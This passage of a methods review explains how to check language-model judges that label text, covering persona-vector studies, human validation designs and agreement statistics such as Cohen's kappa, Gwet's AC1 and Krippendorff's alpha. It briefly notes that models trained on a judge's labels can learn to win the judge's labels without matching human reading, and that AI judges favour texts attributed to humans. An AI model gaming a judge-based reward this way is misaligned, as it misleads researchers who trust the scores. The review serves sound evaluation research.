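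### Checking the judge on clear cases

Chen and colleagues developed the scoring method for work on persona vectors. To make a persona vector, researchers have a model write some responses that show a trait and others that don't. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, and subtract the average for the responses without the trait from the average for those with it. The difference is the vector, a direction inside the model. Adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, usually strengthens the trait.

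In this work, the judge's scores often determine which responses go into each set and later measure how much the steering changed the text. Errors in the scores can therefore affect both the vector and the evidence that it works.

According to Zeng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues validated their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings. Two follow-up studies used the same judge and checked it again by showing people pairs of texts and asking which one showed more of the trait:

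- Moskvoretskii and colleagues paired texts that the judge had scored below 20 with texts it had scored above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and another on 173 of 190, which is 91% for both. Humour had the lowest agreement, at 86% to 87%.
- Izawa and colleagues paired scores of 10 to 30 with scores above 80. Three people each compared 60 pairs and agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time on average. Guessing would have given 50%.

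These results show that GPT-4.1-mini can usually tell a text with a lot of a trait from a text with little of it. They are much weaker evidence about texts in between, because even large errors rarely change the order of two scores that are far apart.

Checking a judge only on pairs of texts with widely separated scores makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a careful reader's scores differ from the judge's by random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about a third differ by more than 20. The errors on two texts then combine to a standard deviation of about 28 points. If the judge scored the texts 15 and 75, the reader would put them in the same order about 98% of the time. If it scored them 45 and 55, the reader would do so only about 64% of the time, even though the judge is equally inaccurate in both cases.

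Comparing pairs also can't reveal that a judge scores everything too high. If a judge added 20 points to every score, the order within each pair would not change, but more texts would pass a cut-off of 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use that cut-off to choose the responses for building a vector and to report how often a model shows a trait. Scores between 20 and 70 largely determine which texts pass, but their human check left out that range.

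This may not matter much for the vectors themselves. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work with another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each of the four new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one, where 1 means the same direction. A vector averages over many texts, so some wrong choices near the cut-off have little effect. But if a study reports the share of a generator's texts that show a trait, each wrong choice can change the result.

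Such texts are probably common in ordinary writing. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored a model on ten traits before and after steering it. Without steering, its average score was between 30 and 64 on four traits, including 45.4 for "outgoing" and 51.1 for "consistent". An average can combine very high and very low scores, but comparing unsteered generators is likely to involve many more middling texts than checking extremes does.

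Zeng and colleagues also use cut-offs. They call a trait "natural" to a model if its score averages at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. Their judge was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models they were studying. To check it, they had it and GPT-4.1-mini score the same texts from a third model for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges' scores were similar at the start and rose in a similar pattern as the steering grew stronger. This is some evidence that the judges are interchangeable for those three traits, but the check did not cover the other 50. They advise treating the categories as coarse.

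### Checking the judge across the range

A better check includes texts at every level of the trait. Feng and colleagues steered a model at four strengths, from suppressing a trait to strongly amplifying it, and collected 200 responses, 20 for each of ten traits. Three human experts and two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the responses on a five-point scale without being told how strongly each had been steered. Both judges' ratings correlated at 0.91 on average with the experts' mean ratings, and no trait fell below 0.87. The judges' average rating was 3.28 and the experts' was 3.29, so there was no sign that the judges rated everything too high or too low.

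This is much stronger evidence than the pairs provide, but choosing texts by steering strength does not guarantee that any will have middling scores. In a related test with different questions and the 0 to 100 scale, the average "careless" scores at the four strengths were 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2. If the 20 "careless" responses that the experts rated were split in the same way, a judge could reach a high correlation just by telling the low group from the high one.

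The four averages for "solitary" were 9.2, 30.5, 46.3 and 62.4, which cover the middle of the range far better. The judges' scores for that trait correlated with the experts' at 0.92 and 0.93. This is the study's best evidence that the judges can grade moderate amounts of a trait, but it rests on only 20 texts.

Feng and colleagues also compared the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, that GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for every trait and steering strength. The three averages were never more than four points apart. But averages can match while individual scores differ, because one judge's high scores on some texts can offset its low scores on others. The comparison therefore supports statements about a whole set of texts, but it doesn't show that the label on each text is reliable.

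Geng and colleagues got a less favourable result. They drew 100 responses from ten randomly chosen scales. Their judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, had accepted each response as a clear example, placed it in the middle or scored it towards the opposite trait. The sample roughly preserved the proportions of these three groups within each scale and included at least one response from the third group per scale. Four people then decided which of the two traits each response showed, or chose "hard to say", without seeing the judge's score or the trait in the prompt.

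The judge accepted 82% of the responses in which most people saw the requested trait, and 37% of the others. Of the responses it accepted, 79% showed the trait according to the human vote, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite. These rates imply that most people saw the trait in roughly 63 of the 100 responses, and that the judge accepted about 52 of those and about 14 of the other 37.

About a fifth of the accepted responses failed the human check, even though all of them had extreme scores, above 70 or below 30. So the high agreement in the paired studies comes partly from asking an easier question, not only from avoiding middling texts. Readers can tell which of two texts is more evil even when neither is very evil, but to judge a single text they have to decide whether the trait is there at all. The choice of traits probably matters too, since Geng and colleagues used a far more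 varied set, with some obscure scales.

People found the task difficult too. The judge agreed with annotators on 73% of the responses, nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (76%), but many labels remain uncertain at these rates. Geng and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores are unreliable for fine distinctions and use them only to sort texts into three groups.

Checking persona labels requires enough examples of each category. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort evil texts by motive, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four "roots of evil". The model matched all the human labels for sadism, but only six texts had that label. For idealism, meaning harm in the service of a cause, it found four of the seven texts that people had identified. One or two different decisions would change either result considerably.

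### Style features to count and style features to judge

A program can measure some features of style by counting the words in each sentence, exclamation marks, words in capitals, or headings and bullet points in markdown (the plain-text notation that chatbots use for formatting). Other features, such as voice, tone and sarcasm, depend on meaning, so a person or a language model has to read the text to label them.

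Counting with a program is better than using a language-model judge for features of form, such as sentence length. The program gives the same answer every time and applies the same rule to every generator, and anyone can check how it reached a particular number. A judge labelling sentence length might respond to difficult vocabulary instead. Counting also takes little enough compute to run on every text.

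Counts, like labels, need a codebook. A program that ends a sentence only at a full stop may treat a whole bulleted list as one sentence. A generator that often writes lists would then appear to write the longest sentences, even if each item had only four words. With counts, unlike labels, researchers can find this error by looking at a few odd results and fix it for all the texts at once.

A language-model judge works better than counting when the same words or punctuation can have different meanings. "Great job" can be praise or sarcasm, and an exclamation mark can express joy or anger. Word count is a good but imperfect measure of whether a text is "loquacious", because a long answer to a complicated question isn't loquacious. A judge that sees the question can take that into account.

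Counts can also help test a judged label. One instruction that Izawa and colleagues used to produce the "passionate" persona encourages exclamation marks, and the matching neutral instruction forbids them. People and the judge agreed on all the passionate pairs, but both could have been relying on punctuation. To find out, researchers could compare texts with the same number of exclamation marks, or remove the marks and have the judge rescore the texts. A large fall in the score would suggest that the judge was responding mainly to punctuation.

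Izawa and colleagues noticed that texts with low coherence scores often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks. These features were common in the passionate, humorous and sycophantic texts and rarer in the others. A study could compare coherence across personas to check whether the judge is penalising confused writing or just unusual formatting.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained models to write more varied stories from the same prompt. A judge assigned each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral). They also counted how many stories from the same prompt used each name. They could also have measured dialogue without a judge, as the share of words inside quotation marks, but no simple count would identify a sombre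 story.

On a sample of the data, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. This suggests a judge can apply broad categories like these about as well as people can. But a high overall rate can hide a category that the judge labels poorly, and agreement is easier with only three options. If 80% of the stories had a neutral tone, a judge that labelled every story neutral would be right on tone 80% of the time.

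The judge's labels formed part of the training reward, so the models were learning to write stories that the judge would label differently from one another. A model could succeed by writing stories that the judge labels sombre, even if a person would not find them sombre. People therefore need to check the labels on stories written after training separately.

### When the judge knows who wrote the text

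Information about the author can change a style judgment even when the text stays the same. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They chose 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Then 556 people and thirteen AI models chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style.

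Some of Queneau's styles are formal constraints that a program could check, such as the lipogram, which has to avoid a particular letter. Others, such as "noble" or "dream", leave much more to the reader's judgment.

Each person saw the pairs with no information about the authors, with the correct authors or with the authors swapped. The models judged pairs under the same three conditions. This is how often people and models chose the passage by GPT-4:

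| Authors shown | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were identical in all three conditions. Attributing GPT-4's version to Queneau instead of to GPT-4 made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the models 34.3 points more likely. The models showed a similar preference when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. In a second experiment, fourteen models judged stories written by all fourteen, and the effect was 25.8 points.

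Choosing the better match for a style involves some judgment of quality, so the effect on a purely descriptive label could be smaller. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a researcher comparing how two generators write has good reason not to tell the judge which one wrote each text. Removing the generators' names from the prompt is easy, but hiding the author is harder when the text itself reveals it, as when a chatbot calls itself an AI or mentions the company that made it.

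## Measuring agreement between two sets of labels

The simplest measure of agreement is the observed agreement, p_o, which is the share of texts to which two labellers give the same label. If they label 200 texts and match on 180, p_o is 0.90. But two labellers can match often without responding to anything in the texts. If each says "no" to 93% of texts at random, they will agree on about 87%.

Chance-corrected coefficients therefore compare p_o with p_e, the agreement to expect by chance. Most of them have the same form:

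coefficient = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate p_e. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that p_e can't be observed directly, because it depends on a model of how the labellers would behave if their choices were unrelated.

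Cohen's kappa, the best-known coefficient, calculates chance agreement, p_e, by assuming that the two labellers work independently and that each uses each label at their own rate. For a yes-or-no label, if the first says yes to a share p₁ of texts and the second to a share p₂, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For a longer list, p_e is the product of the two labellers' rates for each label, summed over all labels. Chance agreement is low when there are many labels and the labellers use them evenly, so kappa is close to the observed agreement. Chance agreement affects kappa much more when one label dominates.

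### Two tables with 90% agreement

Suppose two judges decide whether each of 200 texts is about science, which is a common topic in this sample.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 90 | 10 |
| Judge A: no | 10 | 90 |

Each judge labels half the texts "yes", so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

The same judges then decide whether each text is about religion, which is rare.

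| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 4 | 10 |
| Judge A: no | 10 | 176 |

The judges again agree on 180 of the 200 texts, but each now says yes to only 14, or 7%. So p_e = 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. Both judges said yes to four texts, compared with about one expected by chance.

Positive agreement is 2a ÷ (2a + b + c), where a is the number of texts that both judges label yes, b is the number that only the first labels yes, and c is the number that only the second labels yes. It leaves out the texts that both label no. For religion, it is 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29. Negative agreement replaces a with the number of texts that both label no.

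Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different p_e, based on a model that Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. In that model, the labellers are certain about some texts and flip a coin for the rest. Since nobody can see which texts they guessed, Gwet estimates the guessed share as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. Half of the guesses match by chance, so p_e = 2π(1 − π). For religion this is 0.13, whereas kappa's p_e is 0.87. With K labels, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over the labels, divided by K − 1 (*High Agreement and High Prevalence*).

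| Measure | Science | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 |

### The dispute between kappa and AC1

Statisticians call the fall in kappa for rare labels the "kappa paradox". *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, tested both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Vach and Gerke think this study probably helped make AC1 popular.

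The case against kappa is that it can fall even when the labellers are no less accurate. Suppose two labellers each mislabel a random 10% of texts. They agree on 82% of texts, however common the attribute is. If half the texts truly have the attribute, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% do, it is 0.25. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 between the same two cases. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did.

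However, the labels in this example do become less useful. When 5% of the texts have the attribute, each labeller says yes to 14% of all the texts, and only about a third of those yes labels are correct. A researcher studying the texts labelled yes should trust those labels less, as the lower kappa suggests.

Vach and Gerke make the more basic objection that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. If two labellers work independently and say yes equally often, 2π(1 − π) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 can also be high when the two sets of labels are unrelated. Two judges who each said yes to a random 7% of texts would have an AC1 of 0.85, slightly below the 0.89 for religion. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 there,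 while kappa is −0.11.

For a rare topic or persona, the objection seems stronger than the case for AC1. Observed agreement and AC1 mostly reflect how easily the judges can tell that a text is *not* about religion. A claim about the religious texts depends on whether the judges pick out the same ones, and positive agreement measures this most directly. When one judge says yes, the other also says yes in 4 cases out of 14. Kappa adds a comparison with chance. AC1 makes more sense when confirming that an attribute is absent matters as much as finding it, and when the coin-flip model is plausible.

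Some studies report several measures of agreement instead of choosing one. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compared two models' labels of research papers, gives observed agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label. This lets readers see the effect of prevalence, but Menzner and Leidner warn that the coefficients estimate different quantities and are not interchangeable. They advise researchers to name their main coefficient before seeing which gives the most flattering result.

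None of these figures shows whether the two judges would report the same prevalence. In the religion table both find 7% because their disagreements happen to cancel out, but with another generator the disagreements might not cancel.

### Three judges and a rare label

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, November 2025) shows how misleading a high percentage can be. In the study, medical chatbots answered questions from simulated mental health patients. Three small open models, versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then acted as judges and labelled the answers using the same prompt. One yes-or-no label, "manage", recorded whether the answer told the patient how to cope at home. Another, "visit", recorded advice to go to a clinic or emergency room. The third, "resource", recorded a suggestion such as a lab test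 or a specialist referral, and it was rare.

| Judges | Manage: agreement | Manage: kappa | Resource: agreement | Resource: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% | 0.000 | 97.6% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% | 0.000 | 96.2% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% | 0.480 | 96.2% | 0.375 |

The average kappa across all three labels and all three pairs of judges was 0.118, which includes the poor agreement on "manage" and "visit". For "resource" alone, the average was 0.125.

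The zeros have a simple explanation. When one labeller gives every text the same label, the observed agreement always equals p_e, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports this for some sets of human labels. (If both labellers give every text the same label, kappa is 0 ÷ 0 and has no value at all.)

The published figures fit this explanation. If Llama never labelled an answer yes for "resource", it disagreed with each of the other judges only where that judge labelled yes. OLMo would then have labelled 2.4% of answers yes, and Qwen 3.8%. Since those two judges agree on 96.2% of answers, about 1.2% of answers must have a yes label from both. These shares give a kappa of 0.375, matching the table. If Llama labelled every answer yes for "manage", the same calculation gives 0.480, which also matches.

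The low average therefore combines two problems. One judge did not distinguish between the answers at all on these two labels. The other two did, and they partly agreed, with a positive agreement of about 0.39 on "resource". An average kappa cannot show this, but the rate at which each judge said yes, which Liu and colleagues also plot, can. Llama, for example, found "manage" and "visit" advice in nearly every answer.

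The disagreement changed the conclusions of Liu and colleagues' study, which compared answers to questions written in different styles. In one chatbot's answers, OLMo found "visit" advice more often when the question lacked detail. Qwen found it more often when the question was detailed, and both differences were statistically significant. Current judges are far stronger than these three, so the low kappas are weak evidence of how well today's models would agree. But a judge that almost never uses a label can still match the others on 97% of texts.

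### Scores, weights and correlation

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 5 against a 6 on a seven-point scale counts as much as a 1 against a 7. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w·o ÷ Σ w·e

The sums run over every pair of labels the two judges could give. For each pair, o is the share of texts with that pair, e is the share expected by chance, and w is the weight of the disagreement, from 0 for a match to 1 for the two ends of the scale. A 5 against a 6 counts as one sixth of the largest disagreement with linear weights, and one thirty-sixth with quadratic weights.

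Many studies of graded labels report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it stays the same if one judge adds a point to every score. Suppose one judge scores five texts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another scores the same texts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
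| Kappa, linear weights | 0.44 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.80 |

A correlation of 1 is good enough for ranking the texts. But if a score of 5 or more means that a text shows the trait, the first judge finds it in two texts and the second in three. Kappa with quadratic weights penalizes differences between the judges' scores almost as little as the correlation does, so a study that reports weighted kappa without naming the weights omits important information about how it measured agreement.

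Real judges' scores can also correlate strongly without agreeing closely. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, three model judges scored 300 items. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83, but only 59% matched exactly, while 92% were within one point. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on whether answers were correct. Thirty-six of them correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of those agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

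The intraclass correlation compares the variation between texts with the total variation in scores. Some versions penalise one set of scores for being consistently higher than the other, and some do not. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls the first kind "absolute agreement" and the second "consistency". A study should name the version it uses.

Correlations also depend on which texts researchers choose, much as kappa depends on prevalence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 texts, chosen to include plenty of low, middling and high scores. This wide range raises the agreement, as the paper notes, yet the correlation was still only 0.14 for deference, compared with 0.60 for guardedness.

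### More than two labellers, and missing labels

Kappa needs exactly two labellers who have both labelled every text. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them and allows gaps, which is useful when a judge sometimes returns "failed". Its formula is alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, breaks the calculation into steps, which a tiny invented example can illustrate. Three judges label four texts:

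| Text | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | missing |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | missing | missing |

1. Drop text 4, because a single label has nothing to agree with. Eight labels remain, four yes and four no.
2. Compare the labels within each text, so that each label counts once in total. The two labels of text 2 differ and the other six match, so D_o = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
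3. Pool the eight labels and work out how often two drawn at random would differ. This is D_e = (2 × 4 × 4) ÷ (8 × 7) = 0.57.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.57, or 0.56.

For graded scores, researchers measure how far apart two scores are, for example by their squared difference, instead of only checking whether they match. The rest of the method stays the same.

For two labellers and unordered labels, alpha is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James describes it that way. Alpha pools both labellers' labels to calculate chance agreement, as the older Scott's pi does, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each labeller's own rates. The difference can matter when two judges give the same label at different rates. Suppose judge A says yes to 80 of 100 texts, and judge B says yes to 40 of those 80 and no to the rest. They agree on 60 texts. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, but alpha is 0.17 because it counts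 the difference in how often they say yes as part of their disagreement.

### Labels in the judge's own words

All these formulas require a way to tell whether two labels are the same. With an open vocabulary, researchers first have to decide whether labels such as "algorithm design" and "algorithmic problem solving" match. They could require identical words after removing capitals and plurals, or write a list of synonyms. They could also compare embeddings and count pairs above a similarity threshold as matches, or ask another model whether two labels mean the same thing.

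A looser matching rule always produces more agreement, but some of the gain may be due to chance. To estimate chance agreement, researchers can shuffle one judge's labels among the texts and count how many pairs still match under the same rule. This gives a p_e for any matching rule. Suppose 60% of texts match under a strict rule, and 5% match after shuffling. The corrected agreement is 0.55 ÷ 0.95, or 0.58. If 80% match under a loose rule, and 40% match after shuffling, the corrected agreement is 0.67, so the gain from loosening the rule falls from 20 points to nine after correction.

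Broad and narrow labels need separate agreement figures. Suppose two judges choose the same broad topic for 150 of 200 texts, and also the same narrow topic for 105 of those 150. They agree on 75% of texts at the broad level and 52.5% at the narrow level, and when they agree on the broad topic, they agree on the narrow one 70% of the time. Another pair could have the same 52.5% narrow agreement after choosing the same broad topic for 190 texts and the same narrow topic for only about 55% of those. The first pair's codebook needs clearer boundaries between broad topics, while the second pair's needs clearer divisions within each broad topic.

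To get one figure for both levels, Menzner and Leidner recommend alpha with a distance designed for the hierarchy. The distance could be 0 if both levels match, 0.5 if only the broad one does and 1 otherwise. Alpha depends on the value chosen for these partial matches.

### Texts with several labels

If judges can give a text several labels, they can agree in part. Suppose one judge labels a Python script "programming" and "mathematics", and another labels it only "programming", using a list of 24 topics. There are several ways to score this:

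- Exact match gives 0.
- Hamming agreement treats each topic as a separate yes-or-no decision. The judges agree on 23 of the 24, which gives 0.96.
- Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared labels by the number that either judge used, which gives 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50.
- MASI multiplies the Jaccard figure by a further penalty, two thirds when one set of labels contains the other, which gives 0.33.

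Hamming agreement is so high because it counts as agreement the 22 topics that neither judge chose. Menzner and Leidner show the effect on four news sentences that three human annotators labelled using a list of 31 types of bias. The annotators never used 20 of the types.

| Measure | All 31 types | The 11 types used |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming agreement | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Chance-corrected, pooled rates | 0.23 | 0.23 |
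| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Four sentences are too few to show how reliable the annotators are, but the arithmetic holds for any sample. Adding topics that nobody uses to the list raises the Hamming figure and AC1. It does not change the pooled-rate coefficient, which is nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha with Hamming distance, because that coefficient gives no weight to unused labels. The coefficient is still an average over labels, so a study of the religious texts that generators write should report agreement on religion separately.

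### How precise a coefficient is

A kappa from a sample of texts is an estimate, and the bootstrap shows roughly how much it would vary from sample to sample. From 100 labelled texts, a program draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both judges' labels together for each text and calculates kappa for the new set. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappas give a 95% confidence interval.

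The two earlier tables, cut to 100 texts with the same proportions, give very different intervals:

| Attribute | Both yes | Both no | Disagreements | Kappa | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Religion | 2 | 88 | 10 | 0.23 | −0.06 to 0.55 |

For religion, the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a fair amount. The kappa estimate depends on the only two texts that both judges labelled yes. About 13% of the resamples contain neither text, and in those kappa cannot be above zero. A larger random sample would help, but both judges would label most of the added texts no. Adding texts that at least one judge labelled yes is more efficient, as long as the analysis then weights them to match their real share of all the texts.

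Published intervals are wide too. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), each pair of human annotators labelled 40 newspaper articles in common. One pair had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Pooling the pairs' 120 articles gave a kappa of 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85.

In a very small sample, one label can change the agreement score substantially. *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with two biologists on 20 items. Alpha was 0.90 with one biologist, which amounts to one disagreement, and a second disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.80. With the other biologist, alpha was 1.00. Bootstrapping can't show the uncertainty in that perfect score, because every resample of 20 matches is also 20 matches. But a pair that disagreed on 14% of all items would match on all 20 about one time in twenty.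 Dobrowolska and colleagues reasonably call the test a sanity check.

If a generator wrote several texts from each prompt, the bootstrap interval should be computed by resampling whole prompts, since texts from the same prompt tend to be alike. To compare two coefficients, such as two judges' agreement with a person, the bootstrap should use the same resampled texts for both. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use this paired method to see how alpha changes when a model replaces one of several human annotators.

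### "Substantial" and other verbal thresholds

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Krippendorff's stricter guidelines advise relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's guidelines.

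Neither set of limits follows from the mathematics. Landis and Koch acknowledged that theirs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but thought them useful as a guide. The verbal categories also suggest more precision than most samples allow. The Polish interval, for example, runs from 0.16 ("slight") to 0.73 ("substantial").

The problems with Landis and Koch's scale get worse when it is applied to coefficients other than kappa. On the labels for religion, kappa would count as "fair" agreement and AC1 as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to using the scale's words for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls this inappropriate.

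How much agreement a study needs depends on its claim. A gap as large as Kwon and Zou's in mathematics and programming could remain even if the judges disagreed about many texts, but their two-point gap in religion could disappear even if the judges' kappa were "almost perfect".

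## Checking labels against human annotators

Yang and colleagues found that few studies check their judge's labels against human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) write in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that studies that do usually report an agreement score but give no rule for deciding whether it is high enough.

### Choosing the texts and the annotators

Researchers can start with a random sample of the labelled texts, because the judge's error rate on the sample estimates its error rate on all of them. However, random sampling is inefficient for rare labels. If 3% of the texts are about religion, a random sample of 200 will contain about six of them, too few to show whether the judge can recognise religion. Researchers can instead sample more of the texts that the judge labelled "religion", then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to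 its share of all the texts.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 texts, and people then read 150 from each group:

| Judge's label | All texts | Texts checked | Religious, according to people | Estimated religious texts in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 300 | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| Not religion | 9,700 | 150 | 3 | 194 |

The judge found an estimated 55% of the religious texts in the full set, or 240 of about 434. The unweighted sample gives 98% (120 of 123), which is too high because each missed text in the sample stands for about 65 in the full set. The 55% estimate is rough because it depends on just three missed texts among the 150 checked that were labelled "not religion". The 95% interval for 3 out of 150 runs from 0.4% to 5.7%, so the judge could have found anywhere from about 30% to 86% of the religious texts. Reading more of the texts labelled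 "not religion" would narrow this range. Checking only the texts labelled "religion" would have shown that 80% of those labels were right, but not how many religious texts the judge missed.

Annotators should use the same codebook as the judge, without seeing the judge's label, which could sway them. They shouldn't see the generator's name either, since Haverals and Martin found that naming an author sways people's judgments of style. At least two people should label each text separately, because with only one annotator, researchers can't tell the judge's mistakes from the annotator's.

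Researchers usually rewrite the prompt after seeing where the judge goes wrong. They then need fresh texts for the final test, because the new prompt may be fitted to the old ones. Picking the best of several prompts creates the same problem. If 20 prompts are all 80% accurate and their scores on the same 100 texts vary independently, the best will score about 87% on average, by luck. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. They used three of 19 messages written from such a user's point of view to train the raters and refine the criteria, and kept the other 16 for their results.

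### What a human label is evidence of

Whether a reply suggests seeing a doctor is close to a matter of fact, so an annotator who misses the suggestion has made a mistake. Flattery depends much more on how readers take the reply, so one annotator's label of "flattering" is evidence about one reader. Finding out how the text comes across requires several readers of the kind the study is about. If six out of ten readers find a text manipulative, reporting that proportion describes the text better than labelling it "manipulative".

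Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons people give different labels: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to pick one answer when two seem reasonable. More careful annotators would remove only the lapses. A majority vote hides all three and sometimes discards the most informative label. Calderon and colleagues point out that in work on hate speech, the one annotator who recognises an offensive text often comes from an underrepresented group.

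The annotators' expertise matters too. Reese and colleagues wrote their criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists, but the two raters had no clinical training. Their kappa of 0.80 shows that two briefed people can apply the criteria consistently, but it is weaker evidence that a clinician would agree with them about which replies validate a delusion.

### People's agreement as a yardstick

Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with people to the people's agreement with each other. This is fairer than expecting 100%, but a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each get a random 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, they agree on only 82% of them, but a perfect judge would agree with each person on 90%. A judge that only matches the agreement between people is about as accurate as one annotator, if its errors are unrelated to theirs. If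 it makes the same errors as people, it will seem more accurate than it is.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models reply when a user disputes their answer. A judge recorded four attributes of each reply:

- what happened to the original claim (the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced it)
- whose authority the model relied on
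- how it treated the user socially
- what support it offered

It also recorded whether the model apologised. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The kappas were:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B and first expert | GPT-5.4-mini and first expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
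| Social treatment | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Support | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Apology | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

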